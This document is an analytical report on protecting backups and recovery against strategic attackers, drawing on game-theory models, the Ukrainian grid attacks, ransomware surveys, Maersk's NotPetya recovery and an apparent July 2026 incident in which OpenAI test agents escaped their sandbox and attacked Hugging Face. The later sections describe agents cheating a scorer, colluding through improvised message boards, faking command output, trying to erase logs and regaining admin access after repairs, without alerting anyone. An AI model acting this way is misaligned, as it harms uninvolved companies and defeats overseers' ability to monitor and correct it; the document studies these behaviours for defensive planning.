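A defender may not know whether the threat is strategic. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) compared the mistake of planning for a strategic attacker when the attacker is not strategic with the reverse mistake. They used estimates of terrorism losses for 47 American urban areas and the $675 million in security grants that the government gave those areas in 2004. Plans based on game theory were generally the better choice, even when the attacker was considerably more likely to be non-strategic than strategic.

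The three-site example gives a similar result if one site is certain to be hit, either by an attacker or by an accident, and accidents fall on the sites in the same proportions as before. The strategic plan has a lower expected loss than the accident plan once the chance of an attack exceeds about 36 per cent. Between about 29 and 44 per cent, a compromise of 20 units on the first site and 30 on the third does better than either. A planner who is unsure whether a misaligned AI would target recovery faces the same choice, although nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

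### Protection against both kinds of threat

So far the attacker has chosen only where to strike. It can also choose how hard to try, and Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, examined how this affects the value of defences. In their illustration, the chance that an attack does damage is

P = a / (10 × (a + d + c))

where a is the attacker's effort, d the defender's spending and c the security the site has to begin with. Take c as 1, and suppose that success is worth 500 units of effort to the attacker. With no added defence, the attacker's best effort is about 6.1 units, which gives it an 8.6 per cent chance of success. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker does best by doubling its effort to 12.5, and its chance falls to 5 per cent. A planner who expected the effort to stay the same would have predicted 3.3 per cent. With further spending the attacker's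 effort declines, but it gives up only when the defender has spent 49. If success is worth only 25 to the attacker, any defence reduces its effort, and spending 1.5 is enough to make it give up.

An attacker with many possible targets can also respond to a stronger defence at one by moving to another. Zhuang and Bier concluded that strengthening many targets one by one therefore tends to be a poor use of money. Protection against natural disasters becomes better value by comparison, as does protection that is not specific to one threat, which they call all-hazards. They did not apply the same criticism to intelligence or border security, which protect many targets at once. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang later treated all-hazards protection as a separate option in a similar model, in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (2009).

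A mobile repair crew is an example of all-hazards protection. Suppose the defender of the three sites spends the whole budget on a crew that can remove x units of loss wherever the damage occurs. The expected loss from accidents is then 36 − 0.5x, and the worst loss from a single attack is 100 − x. If x is above 30, the crew does better against accidents than the plan designed for accidents. If x is above 35, it also does better against an attacker than the strategic plan. The crew has this advantage because it can choose where to go after the damage is done.

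But the attacker may strike the crew first, perhaps by wiping its maps or cutting off its fuel, and the losses then return to 100, 80 and 60. Because all three sites now depend on one crew, they are exposed to a common-cause failure that the separate defences did not have. Attacks on two sites at once would also strain the crew. Two smaller crews, each with its own vehicles and paper maps, might reduce the damage from an accident by less, but they would be harder to disable.

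### What to disclose and what to hide

Zhuang and Bier advise defenders to advertise their investments. They proved that a defender who invests first, in view of the attacker, does at least as well as one who invests in secret, provided the attacker has a single best response. The defender can always make openly the investment it would have made in secret, and may find a better one. In one of their cases, only an open defence stops the attack. If a secret defence kept the attacker away, the defender would have no reason to keep paying for it, and the target would then be worth attacking again.

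Information can discourage an attack in other ways. In Brown and Cox's example with attacks A and B, an attacker who can test both in advance will find 28 per cent of the time that neither works, and will then do nothing. Without the tests it would have attacked every time. They suggest that defenders publish credible information about their research and countermeasures, which would be pointless against an earthquake. (Whether an AI could be put off in this way is a question about its goals as well as its information.)

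These results apply to defences that still work when the attacker knows about them, such as a thick vault door or a network with no outside connection. Other defences depend on secrecy. Ten hidden copies of a land register lose most of their value if somebody publishes their addresses, and the defender gains nothing from the attacker knowing them.

Governments make it known that their missile submarines exist and that the missiles work, to deter enemies from striking first. They keep the patrol routes secret, because an enemy who knew them might sink the submarines before they could fire. The submarines also keep moving, so information about their positions quickly goes out of date. Even at a slow 5 knots, a submarine can be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of its last known position a day later, which in open water is an area of some 150,000 square kilometres. A missile silo's position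 is easy to find and never changes, so the silo has to rely on thick concrete for protection.

Defenders can't hide a data centre by moving it like this, but they can take an encrypted disk to another town by van. Each trip, though, adds a driver to the insiders who could reveal the disk's location.

A defender that cannot protect every site at once can reduce its expected loss by choosing at random which one to protect. Suppose the defender of the three sites has no money to divide among them, only one guard team that can fully protect a single site. If the team always stays at the first site, the attacker strikes the second and causes a loss of 80. The defender does better by drawing lots each night, with a 49 per cent chance of sending the team to the first site, 36 per cent to the second and 15 per cent to the third. An attack on any of the three then causes an average loss of about 51.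 The defender could publish these odds without weakening the defence, as long as the attacker does not learn the result of the draw before striking.

### An attacker who can read the plan

If the attacker does learn the result, drawing lots is worse than never moving the team. On nights when the team is at the first site, the attacker strikes the second and causes a loss of 80. On all other nights it strikes the unprotected first site and causes a loss of 100. The average loss is about 90, compared with 80 for a team that never moves. With these odds, drawing lots is better only if the attacker's chance of seeing the result is below about 74 per cent.

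An AI that could read the defender's email would therefore most weaken the defences that rely on secrecy, movement or random choice. The plan that spends 35, 15 and 0 on the three sites would still limit the loss from a single attack to 65, even if the AI had read it. A defender who suspects that the enemy is reading everything should spend more on defences that work when the enemy knows about them and less on hiding places.

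The defender can also keep some decisions out of the messages. The guards could decide by rolling dice at the gate and not tell headquarters. A submarine on patrol can receive orders without transmitting a reply that would reveal its position. Such secrecy weakens coordination, because headquarters doesn't know where its own people are and can't easily correct a mistake.

An attacker who reads no messages may still be able to infer the plan from invoices and delivery schedules, or by reproducing the planners' reasoning. If the planners used an AI model to list hiding places, an attacker with a copy of the same model could give it the same task and start by searching the places it suggests. This can reveal how a defender makes choices, but not the result of a fair die roll. To learn that, the attacker needs a camera, an informer or access to a machine that holds the result.

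The figure of 65 is correct only if the defender's estimates are. The 35 units of protection at the first site must remove 35 units of loss even after the attacker has studied the protection and looked for a way round it. The list of sites must also be complete. If the planners overlooked a fourth site with a possible loss of 90, an attacker who reads the plan can see that the site is missing and strike there.

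## What happens when human attackers go after recovery itself?

In December 2015, attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine and tried to stop the electricity companies from restoring power. Investigators later published detailed accounts of what both sides did, so the case is good evidence of how much deliberate attacks impair recovery. There are far more cases of criminals destroying backups to extort a ransom, but the figures are less reliable.

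### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December, operators at a regional electricity distributor saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers, the switches that connect a substation to its lines. The attackers struck two other distributors within about half an hour, and some 225,000 customers lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of disconnected substations at more than 50 and finds that the attackers may have got into the companies' networks as early as May 2014, through emails with malicious attachments. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state.

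Opening the breakers was enough to cause the blackout. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's warning centre, all the attackers' other tools served to get them in or to delay the repair. They ruined the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a clean computer. They erased many of the companies' computers. In at least one company they had also set the emergency power supply to switch off, so that its own offices or data centres would lose power too. Thousands of calls tied up another company's call centre, although SANS and E-ISAC think this was probably meant to frustrate customers, not to hide the extent of the blackout.

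*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, concludes that the attackers erased computers, ruined devices and cut emergency power to interfere with restoration. The investigators relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence independently, but the accounts they heard largely agreed.

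The companies still restored the power by sending engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. But more than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and needed people at the substations for jobs that a dispatcher used to do from a desk. If a winter storm had hit in those months, they would have had fewer staff to spare.

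These attackers met most of the conditions for defeating recovery. They wanted to prolong the blackout, had learned to use three different control systems, and coordinated their strikes. But they could not operate a handle in a substation remotely or stop the crews from driving there. Ruining the remote controls also meant that the attackers could no longer use them to reopen the breakers that the crews had closed.

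An operator with working remote controls can close a breaker in moments, so the sabotage probably turned a short interruption into one that lasted hours. Nobody can measure the delay exactly, because there was no similar attack without sabotage for comparison. SANS and E-ISAC rated the impact on Ukraine as a whole as low. A larger attack would have strained manual recovery more. If crews who can restore 50 substations in six hours had to restore 500 without help, they would need about two and a half days, and hospitals' emergency generators might run out of fuel by then.

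### The attack on Kyiv in 2016

SANS and E-ISAC warned in March 2016 that the attackers would probably change their methods as defences improved. Nine months later, another attack cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness*. Power returned after just over an hour. The malware, known as Industroyer or Crashoverride, could open breakers and also deleted configuration files to slow recovery.

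*CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report by the industrial security company Dragos, estimated that such malware could cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a later, more alarming view from Dragos researcher Joe Slowik. The malware contained a tool for disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerously high. Slowik thinks the attackers wanted the relays disabled when the power came back. A surge could then have damaged transmission equipment, and the outage might have lasted months.

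The tool failed because of errors in its code, and the attackers took over fewer control systems than they intended. As a result, they did less harm than in 2015, although their plan seems to have been more ambitious. If Slowik is right about that plan, restoring the power would itself have caused the damage. Restoring power quickly had helped the distributors in 2015, but this time an engineer who hurried to reconnect a line with disabled relays could have made the blackout much longer. Checking the relays first would prevent this but would delay the recovery somewhat.

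Slowik inferred the attackers' intentions from their code and the order of their actions. He acknowledged that other safeguards might have prevented physical damage even if the tool had worked. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal reference work from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, says the attack's real purpose is unclear.

Malware from the same family appeared in Ukraine again in 2022, and UC Santa Cruz (2024) reports a further attack that combined cyber and physical strikes on the grid. Physical strikes weaken the manual fallback because crews can't operate a burned-down breaker by hand and may have to wait for the shelling to stop.

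### Ransomware and backups

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files, and the criminals who planted it offer to sell the key. A victim with good backups doesn't need the key, so the criminals have a reason to destroy the backups before they demand payment.

Most figures on how often attackers target backups come from companies that sell security or backup products. The most detailed are from a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne carried out in early 2024 for Sophos, a security company. Sophos' *The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) says the survey covered 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are increasingly targeting backups* reports that 94 per cent of them said the attackers had gone after their backups. According to Sophos, 57 per cent of these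 attempts succeeded, so slightly more than half of all the victims had their backups compromised.

Those victims did worse on every measure in the comparison below, which comes from SC Media's *Compromised backups send ransomware recovery costs soaring*.

| Outcome of the attack | Backups compromised | Backups intact |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers managed to encrypt data | 85% | 52% |
| Victim paid the ransom | 67% | 36% |
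| Median demand | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| Median payment | $2 million | $1.062 million |

Security Boulevard's *Sophos* (2024) quotes Sophos's marketing director as saying that the overall cost of recovery was about eight times as high when the attackers had compromised the backups.

The loss of backups probably did not cause all of these differences. Attackers encrypted data far more often where they had also compromised the backups, but deleting a backup does not make the original files easier to encrypt. More skilled attackers, or weaker defences in general, would explain this, much as elite attackers distorted Brown and Cox's imagined attack record. The loss of backups more plausibly explains the higher ransom demands, since a criminal can ask for more from a victim who has no other way to recover the data, but skilled gangs may also choose richer victims.

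The newest survey is Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), for which Vanson Bourne questioned 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries between January and March. All worked for organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered an attack in the past year. The report has no figure for attacks on backups, but it does cover recovery. Among organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66 per cent used backups to get data back, up from 54 per cent in the previous edition, and 48 per cent paid the ransom. Some did both. Of all the victims, 55 per cent recovered fully within a week and 83 per cent within a month, while 3 per cent needed more than three months. The mean recovery cost, excluding any ransom, was $1.7 million, but the median was $375,000, because a minority of very expensive recoveries raised the mean.

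Paying a ransom does not seem to speed up recovery. In Sophos' *Paying the Ransom Doubles Recovery Costs* (2023), 45 per cent of organisations that used backups recovered within a week, compared with 39 per cent of those that paid. The difference is small, perhaps because both groups still had to remove the intruders and rebuild their machines. Such surveys may make recovery look easier than it is, since companies that went bankrupt after an attack are unlikely to respond.

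Veeam, which sells backup software, similarly found in an older report that 93 per cent of ransomware attacks targeted backup storage, according to BetaNews' *Cyber insurance gets more expensive as ransomware attacks target backup storage*. Petri's *Most Organizations Fail to Fully Recover After Ransomware Attacks* describes Veeam's 2026 report, which found that nearly 90 per cent of security leaders were confident of recovering, but that most organisations did not get all their data back. In the newest Sophos survey, only 2 per cent of organisations with encrypted data got nothing back. This is compatible with Veeam's finding because many organisations recover most of their files and lose the rest.

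As backups have improved, criminals have turned to stealing data and threatening to publish it. Backups don't help against this threat, because they can't make stolen medical records secret again. *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) draws on the cases of Coveware, a company now part of Veeam that helps victims respond to ransomware. The average payment in its cases rose by 15 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, to about $680,000, which Coveware attributes to gangs that stole data from large companies without encrypting anything. The median payment fell by 7 per cent, and Coveware thinks the likely reasons include better backups at smaller organisations and a firmer refusal to pay for stolen data.

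Veeam reports that the share of cases ending in payment fell from 77 to 20 per cent over six years. The 20 per cent figure is much lower than the 48 per cent in the Sophos survey, partly because Sophos counted only organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted. Victims who hire a specialist may also be less willing to pay. The gap between the two figures is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure from this industry.

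### Offline and unalterable copies

The American government's *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023) advises organisations to keep encrypted backups offline and test them regularly, because most ransomware gangs look for backups they can reach. It also discusses immutable storage, which doesn't let anyone, even an administrator, change or delete a copy before a set date. An immutable copy can stay connected and up to date, but it depends on software that may have flaws. A tape in a safe doesn't depend on such software, but it goes out of date, so a company that makes a tape every Sunday could lose almost a week's work. Somebody also has to connect the tape to a machine to restore from it.

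Patient attackers can get around both kinds of copy by altering the files before anyone backs them up. The attackers in Ukraine were inside the companies' networks for at least six months. A company that kept its backups for only three months would have had none from before the break-in, and no easy way to tell which files to trust. SANS and E-ISAC therefore recommend locking away known-good copies of control settings and device software. They also recommend recording a digital fingerprint of each important installation program so engineers can check that nobody has changed it.

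Copies of data would not have replaced the ruined devices in the Ukrainian substations, so SANS and E-ISAC also advise companies to consider how many spares they need and to prepare to run parts of the grid separately. CISA tells companies to practise operating or shutting down safely on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The agency had human intruders in mind, but the phrase also describes well a control system that a hostile AI has taken over.

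### The server that survived at Maersk

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world from updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It reached the Danish shipping group Maersk, among other companies. Andy Greenberg, who reconstructed the events for *Wired* in 2018, found no sign that anybody had singled out Maersk. The company's office in Ukraine used the accounting program, and the malware spread automatically from there.

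Maersk had recent backups of most of its servers, but none of its domain controllers, the servers that control who may log in to what. It relied on its roughly 150 domain controllers to copy one another, which works if a few break down, but NotPetya caused a common-cause failure by wiping every one that was connected. One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send its data, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who carried it to Britain.

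Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. During the rebuild, staff kept much of the cargo moving with improvised manual methods. The company put the cost at up to $300 million.

The survival of one controller was less unlikely than it sounds. If each of the 150 had a 1 per cent chance of being offline at any given moment, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was offline when the malware struck would be about 78 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent chance each, it would be about 14 per cent. Ordinary outages therefore give some protection to a network with so many machines in so many countries, provided that the attacker does not wait until all of them are online.

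An attacker who knew about the controller in Ghana and wanted to stop Maersk from recovering would have had no reason to leave it intact. Controllers normally keep a list of one another, so an intruder with administrator access could have noticed that one was not responding and waited for the power to return. If each machine independently had a 1 per cent chance of being offline, all 150 would be online together about 22 per cent of the time. An attacker who checked once a day would wait four or five days on average.

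A copy deliberately stored in a safe is different because it does not reconnect when the power returns. To destroy it, an attacker needs someone in the building or has to trick the staff into plugging it in. The Maersk case therefore supports keeping offline copies, but Maersk's own offline copy survived by luck and would have given little protection against an attacker looking for it.

### Limited aims and resources

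None of these attackers seems to have tried to prevent recovery for good. Ransomware gangs need victims who can still pay and who believe that paying will get their files back. They destroy backups to raise the price, and they have little to gain from destroying every last one after the victim has paid or refused. The attackers of Ukraine's grid could have had larger aims, but Alvaro Cardenas, a researcher quoted by UC Santa Cruz, sees the 2016 attack as intimidation and a show of power. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the 2015 attackers took control without doing excessive damage to the grid.

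These attackers also had limited resources. The 2016 attackers made programming errors that ruined the most dangerous part of their plan, even though a state probably backed them. A criminal gang that spends another month on one stubborn victim has less time for the next, so fairly modest protection can make it give up.

In these cases, attacks on recovery made it slower and more expensive, but hand-operated breakers and backups that the attackers could not reach usually still worked. These attackers had reasons to stop, however. A misaligned AI that saw human recovery as a threat to its goals would have a reason to continue after the first attack, and it might be able to work on many victims at once without neglecting any of them. Its success rate against offline backups could therefore be much higher than a gang's. It could also be lower if the AI had no people or machines to send into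 a building, and we can't tell from human attacks which is more likely.

In 2015 the engineers who drove to the substations met no further resistance once they arrived. An AI that wanted the power to stay off would have had reason to interfere with their phones, their fuel supplies or their orders.

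## Do today's AI systems behave like adversaries of this kind?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The case gives unusually detailed evidence of how current AI systems behave, because investigators could see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

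An AI adversary of this kind would hold a goal over time, model the defences, coordinate with copies of itself, conceal its intentions and interfere with recovery. An AI can have some of these traits without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on isolated machines. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

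Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

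The agents got in by combining previously unknown software flaws with passwords and keys that people had left exposed online. On 11 July one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's machines. They also downloaded four private collections of its source code. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

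OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes company investigators who recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat but thinks most were mainly interested in the scorer, the program that would mark their work. It used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check the classifications closely, and an agent could easily want both.

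Neither motive gave the agents a reason to do Hugging Face lasting harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. In its later experiments, running the models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But similar behaviour had appeared in May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. An agent with a spreadsheet to complete couldn't reach the linked files, so it tried to break into the software server to get internet access. Another left a note on the server to ask whether anyone had a missing protein file.

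### Persistence and knowledge of the defences

Some agents kept to one aim for days and passed it on to other agents. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible. Ten hours later, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the older agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The newer agent later organised hundreds of others. OpenAI found that the longer agents could reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

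However, the agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt, because the results might help the others. One agent with most of its budget left judged that it had almost no chance of success and concluded: "Sacrifice rational." The agents got their goal from the test, and most no longer had it once the test ended. The attack died down when many runs stopped on 12 July, including those of the eleven most important coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents' control stopped the runs, so the group seems to have lost its best-connected members by accident.

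The argument describes an AI with a goal that outlasts any single task, which would give it a reason to care about being switched off. The July agents showed that current systems can pursue an aim persistently, but their aim was narrow and temporary.

They knew a good deal about the defences but were wrong about the most important one. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not use this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have had full marks immediately. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get around the nonexistent check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

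This mistake wasted the agents' time, but it also led them to Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Some agents thought the company might host the scorer or the programs they had to break into. A planner who protects only what a well-informed attacker would want may leave a misinformed attacker's targets unprotected.

The agents did better against defences they could see. They looked for ways around automatic security checks at both companies, but in the samples METR saw, they usually dealt only with whatever blocked the next step.

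### Coordination between copies

In the main message board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Over the next four days they set up personal mailboxes, divided the work into specialised jobs, and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, the remedy Lamport and colleagues described for generals who may be lying.

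The coordination often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed its files after it had asked everyone to leave them alone. Several announced the wrong time for the next wave of machine resets.

The agents' readiness to join the attack matters more for resilience than how well they organised. METR looked at 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

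This is a warning to anyone who plans to use copies of a model to guard backups against other copies. If ten such guards each had a 90 per cent chance of joining an attack, independently of the others, at least one would refuse about 65 per cent of the time. But a refusal helps little if the guard tells nobody, and copies of the same model may not decide independently.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread from there to improvised channels. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests.

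### Concealment

At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent faked the results of some commands, though all the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR finding faked results in the records OpenAI supplied, unless the two organisations are describing different logs.

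The agents aimed to deceive the scorer, but METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. The strongest examples of such reasoning concerned Hugging Face. One agent, for instance, labelled a malicious change to the company's code as temporary diagnostics. The agents wrote out their plans for fooling the scorer in plain words, where an investigator could read them. An adversary that expected people to read its reasoning would have been more careful about what it wrote.

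The evidence on concealment is weaker than the evidence on coordination, because successful concealment leaves little to find. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. In one case the model failed to point out plainly deceptive behaviour. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out.

### Backups and recovery

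Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's account of what the agents wanted describes an attack on backups. According to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), Hugging Face's initial findings showed no evidence that the attackers had altered public models, users' datasets or the software it distributes. One agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete the company's servers. It reasoned that doing so would be outside its task and ethically risky, and as far as METR knows it left the servers alone, though it kept using stolen credentials. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen keys, one agent noticed that it had lost access and decided to wait.

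This is weak evidence about what an AI would do if recovery would interfere with its goal, because destroying backups would not have helped these agents pass their test. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have behaved worse under other conditions.

Some of the agents' actions could still have interfered with recovery. Agents put an altered version of a test program into the store from which OpenAI's machines load trusted copies, to try to get a restarted machine to load it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had loaded the altered version. The agents were trying to make their task easier, but a company that restored its systems from a store altered by an attacker would be installing the attacker's software. Other agents tried to delete logs of their actions, which investigators would need to work out what to repair.

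OpenAI's repairs did not last. On 4 July the agents used the software server so heavily that it failed. Two days later OpenAI had a rebuilt server running, with the known weakness blocked. By 8 July agents had used the new server to reach the internet, and on 13 July they made themselves administrators again through a different flaw. On 19 July agents running on another model found a key and some code that the earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Such a rebuild would probably have been enough after a hardware fault, but it failed here because the agents kept searching for weaknesses.

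The agents also made their own backups. They saved notes on the message board so that a reset would not erase them, and when the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate restored the file from a spare copy. Anyone trying to remove such agents therefore faces the same problem as an attacker hunting for backup sites, because one missed copy may be enough for them to recover. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 stores the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

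### Incoherent failures

The agents' mistakes raise the possibility that AI systems will fail more like careless operators than like strategists. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues try to measure this. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts. Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to make different ones:

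error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

On a multiple-choice question, a biased model keeps picking the same wrong answer, while a model with high variance switches between answers.

| Model's answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 or 18, equally often | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |

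The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors as a sign that a model is pursuing the wrong objective, and compare inconsistent ones to industrial accidents. They found that failures grew less coherent the longer models worked on a task, even after controlling for its difficulty. In a simplified artificial setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. The results support Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

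If they are right, ordinary resilience regains much of its value. Suppose ten agents running the same model each look after one of the ten land register sites, and each has a 0.2 chance of deleting the copy there in a given year. If the deletions come from variance, they are independent, and the chance of losing all ten copies is again about one in ten million. If they come from bias, they are a common-cause failure, because the same situation could lead every agent to make the same mistake, and the chance of losing all ten copies could be as high as 0.2.

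But incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent even though total error falls from 32 to 5. The remaining errors are more random, but the model is much better at achieving its goal.

The measure also works only on tasks where the researchers know the right answer. An AI that answered test questions correctly while waiting for a chance to do harm would show no error to divide into bias and variance.

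Variance can even help attackers who share what they find. If 700 agents each try a different approach, with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent, and the others can then copy it. Something like this happened in July. One agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files, another confirmed the method and posted it, and hundreds of others switched to that attack. METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Although individual agents were often incoherent, the group kept to one broad aim for several days.

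### Accidental and deliberate damage to backups

An agent that deletes a backup by mistake does the same immediate damage as one that does it on purpose, but the two would behave differently afterwards. Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes the largest folder, which happens to contain the backups. It has no reason to look for the backup tape in the safe, and it would not touch the restored folder the next day unless somebody repeated the instruction. An agent that wanted to prevent recovery would search for the tape and delete the restored copy too.

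An accident can still destroy everything if one agent has permission to delete both the data and all the backups. Ten sites protect the land register against random errors only if no single agent or password controls more than a few of them. Agents can also disable a shared system by using it too much, as they did on 4 July when they crashed OpenAI's software server, apparently without meaning to.

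The July agents also suggest a case between accident and hostility. An agent that has cheated on a task might delete a backup because restoring it would undo the cheating. The deletion would be deliberate, and the agent might look for other copies that could expose it, but it would have no reason to continue once the task was over. Keeping backups where agents cannot delete them would protect against both this agent and the careless one.

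Someone who discovers a deleted backup may not know which kind of agent deleted it, and the right response could depend on that. The best clue would be what the agent did afterwards, especially whether it looked for other copies. Investigators can follow those actions only if the agent cannot rewrite the record of them. Many of the July agents had tried to erase earlier entries from the main record, but METR found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

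## What would limit even a very capable AI?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face made plenty of mistakes, and a more capable AI would presumably make fewer. But it would still need electricity, and it could not work out what is in a safe without a clue from some camera, file or person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, argues that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Nobody can be certain, for example, that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. Defenders who can rely on limits that apply to every attacker don't have to outthink the attacker, and they may raise the takeover threshold.

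### Limits on computation, information and matter

RAND, an American research organisation, published three studies in 2025 on the limits of very capable AI. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, by RAND's Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, proposed a preliminary framework for identifying those limits. Later RAND work builds on that framework, using limits from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

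Computational complexity concerns how fast a problem gets harder as it gets bigger. A secret key of 256 binary digits, or bits, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, which counts better programs as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. Even if key-searching power grew as quickly, a defender could offset a year's growth by adding four bits to the key.

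Even a very capable AI would be limited by information, because no amount of thought can extract from data what the data does not contain. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* applies this to forecasting. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting measurements grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Heat and quantum effects make perfect precision impossible, so some forecasts are impossible for any intelligence.

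An attacker may not need a forecast, though. In a reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, a reader said that an AI would come up with plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. An AI that wanted to cut the power during a storm could prepare the attack and wait for a storm to arrive, without knowing next month's weather.

*10 quick takes about AGI* similarly objects that arguments from complexity mostly concern exact methods that must work for every version of a problem as it grows. Suppose an AI wants to send a saboteur to 20 backup sites by the shortest route. There are about 60 million billion possible round trips, and the number grows rapidly with each extra site. But an ordinary computer can find a fairly short route almost at once, and the saboteur would lose little by taking it.

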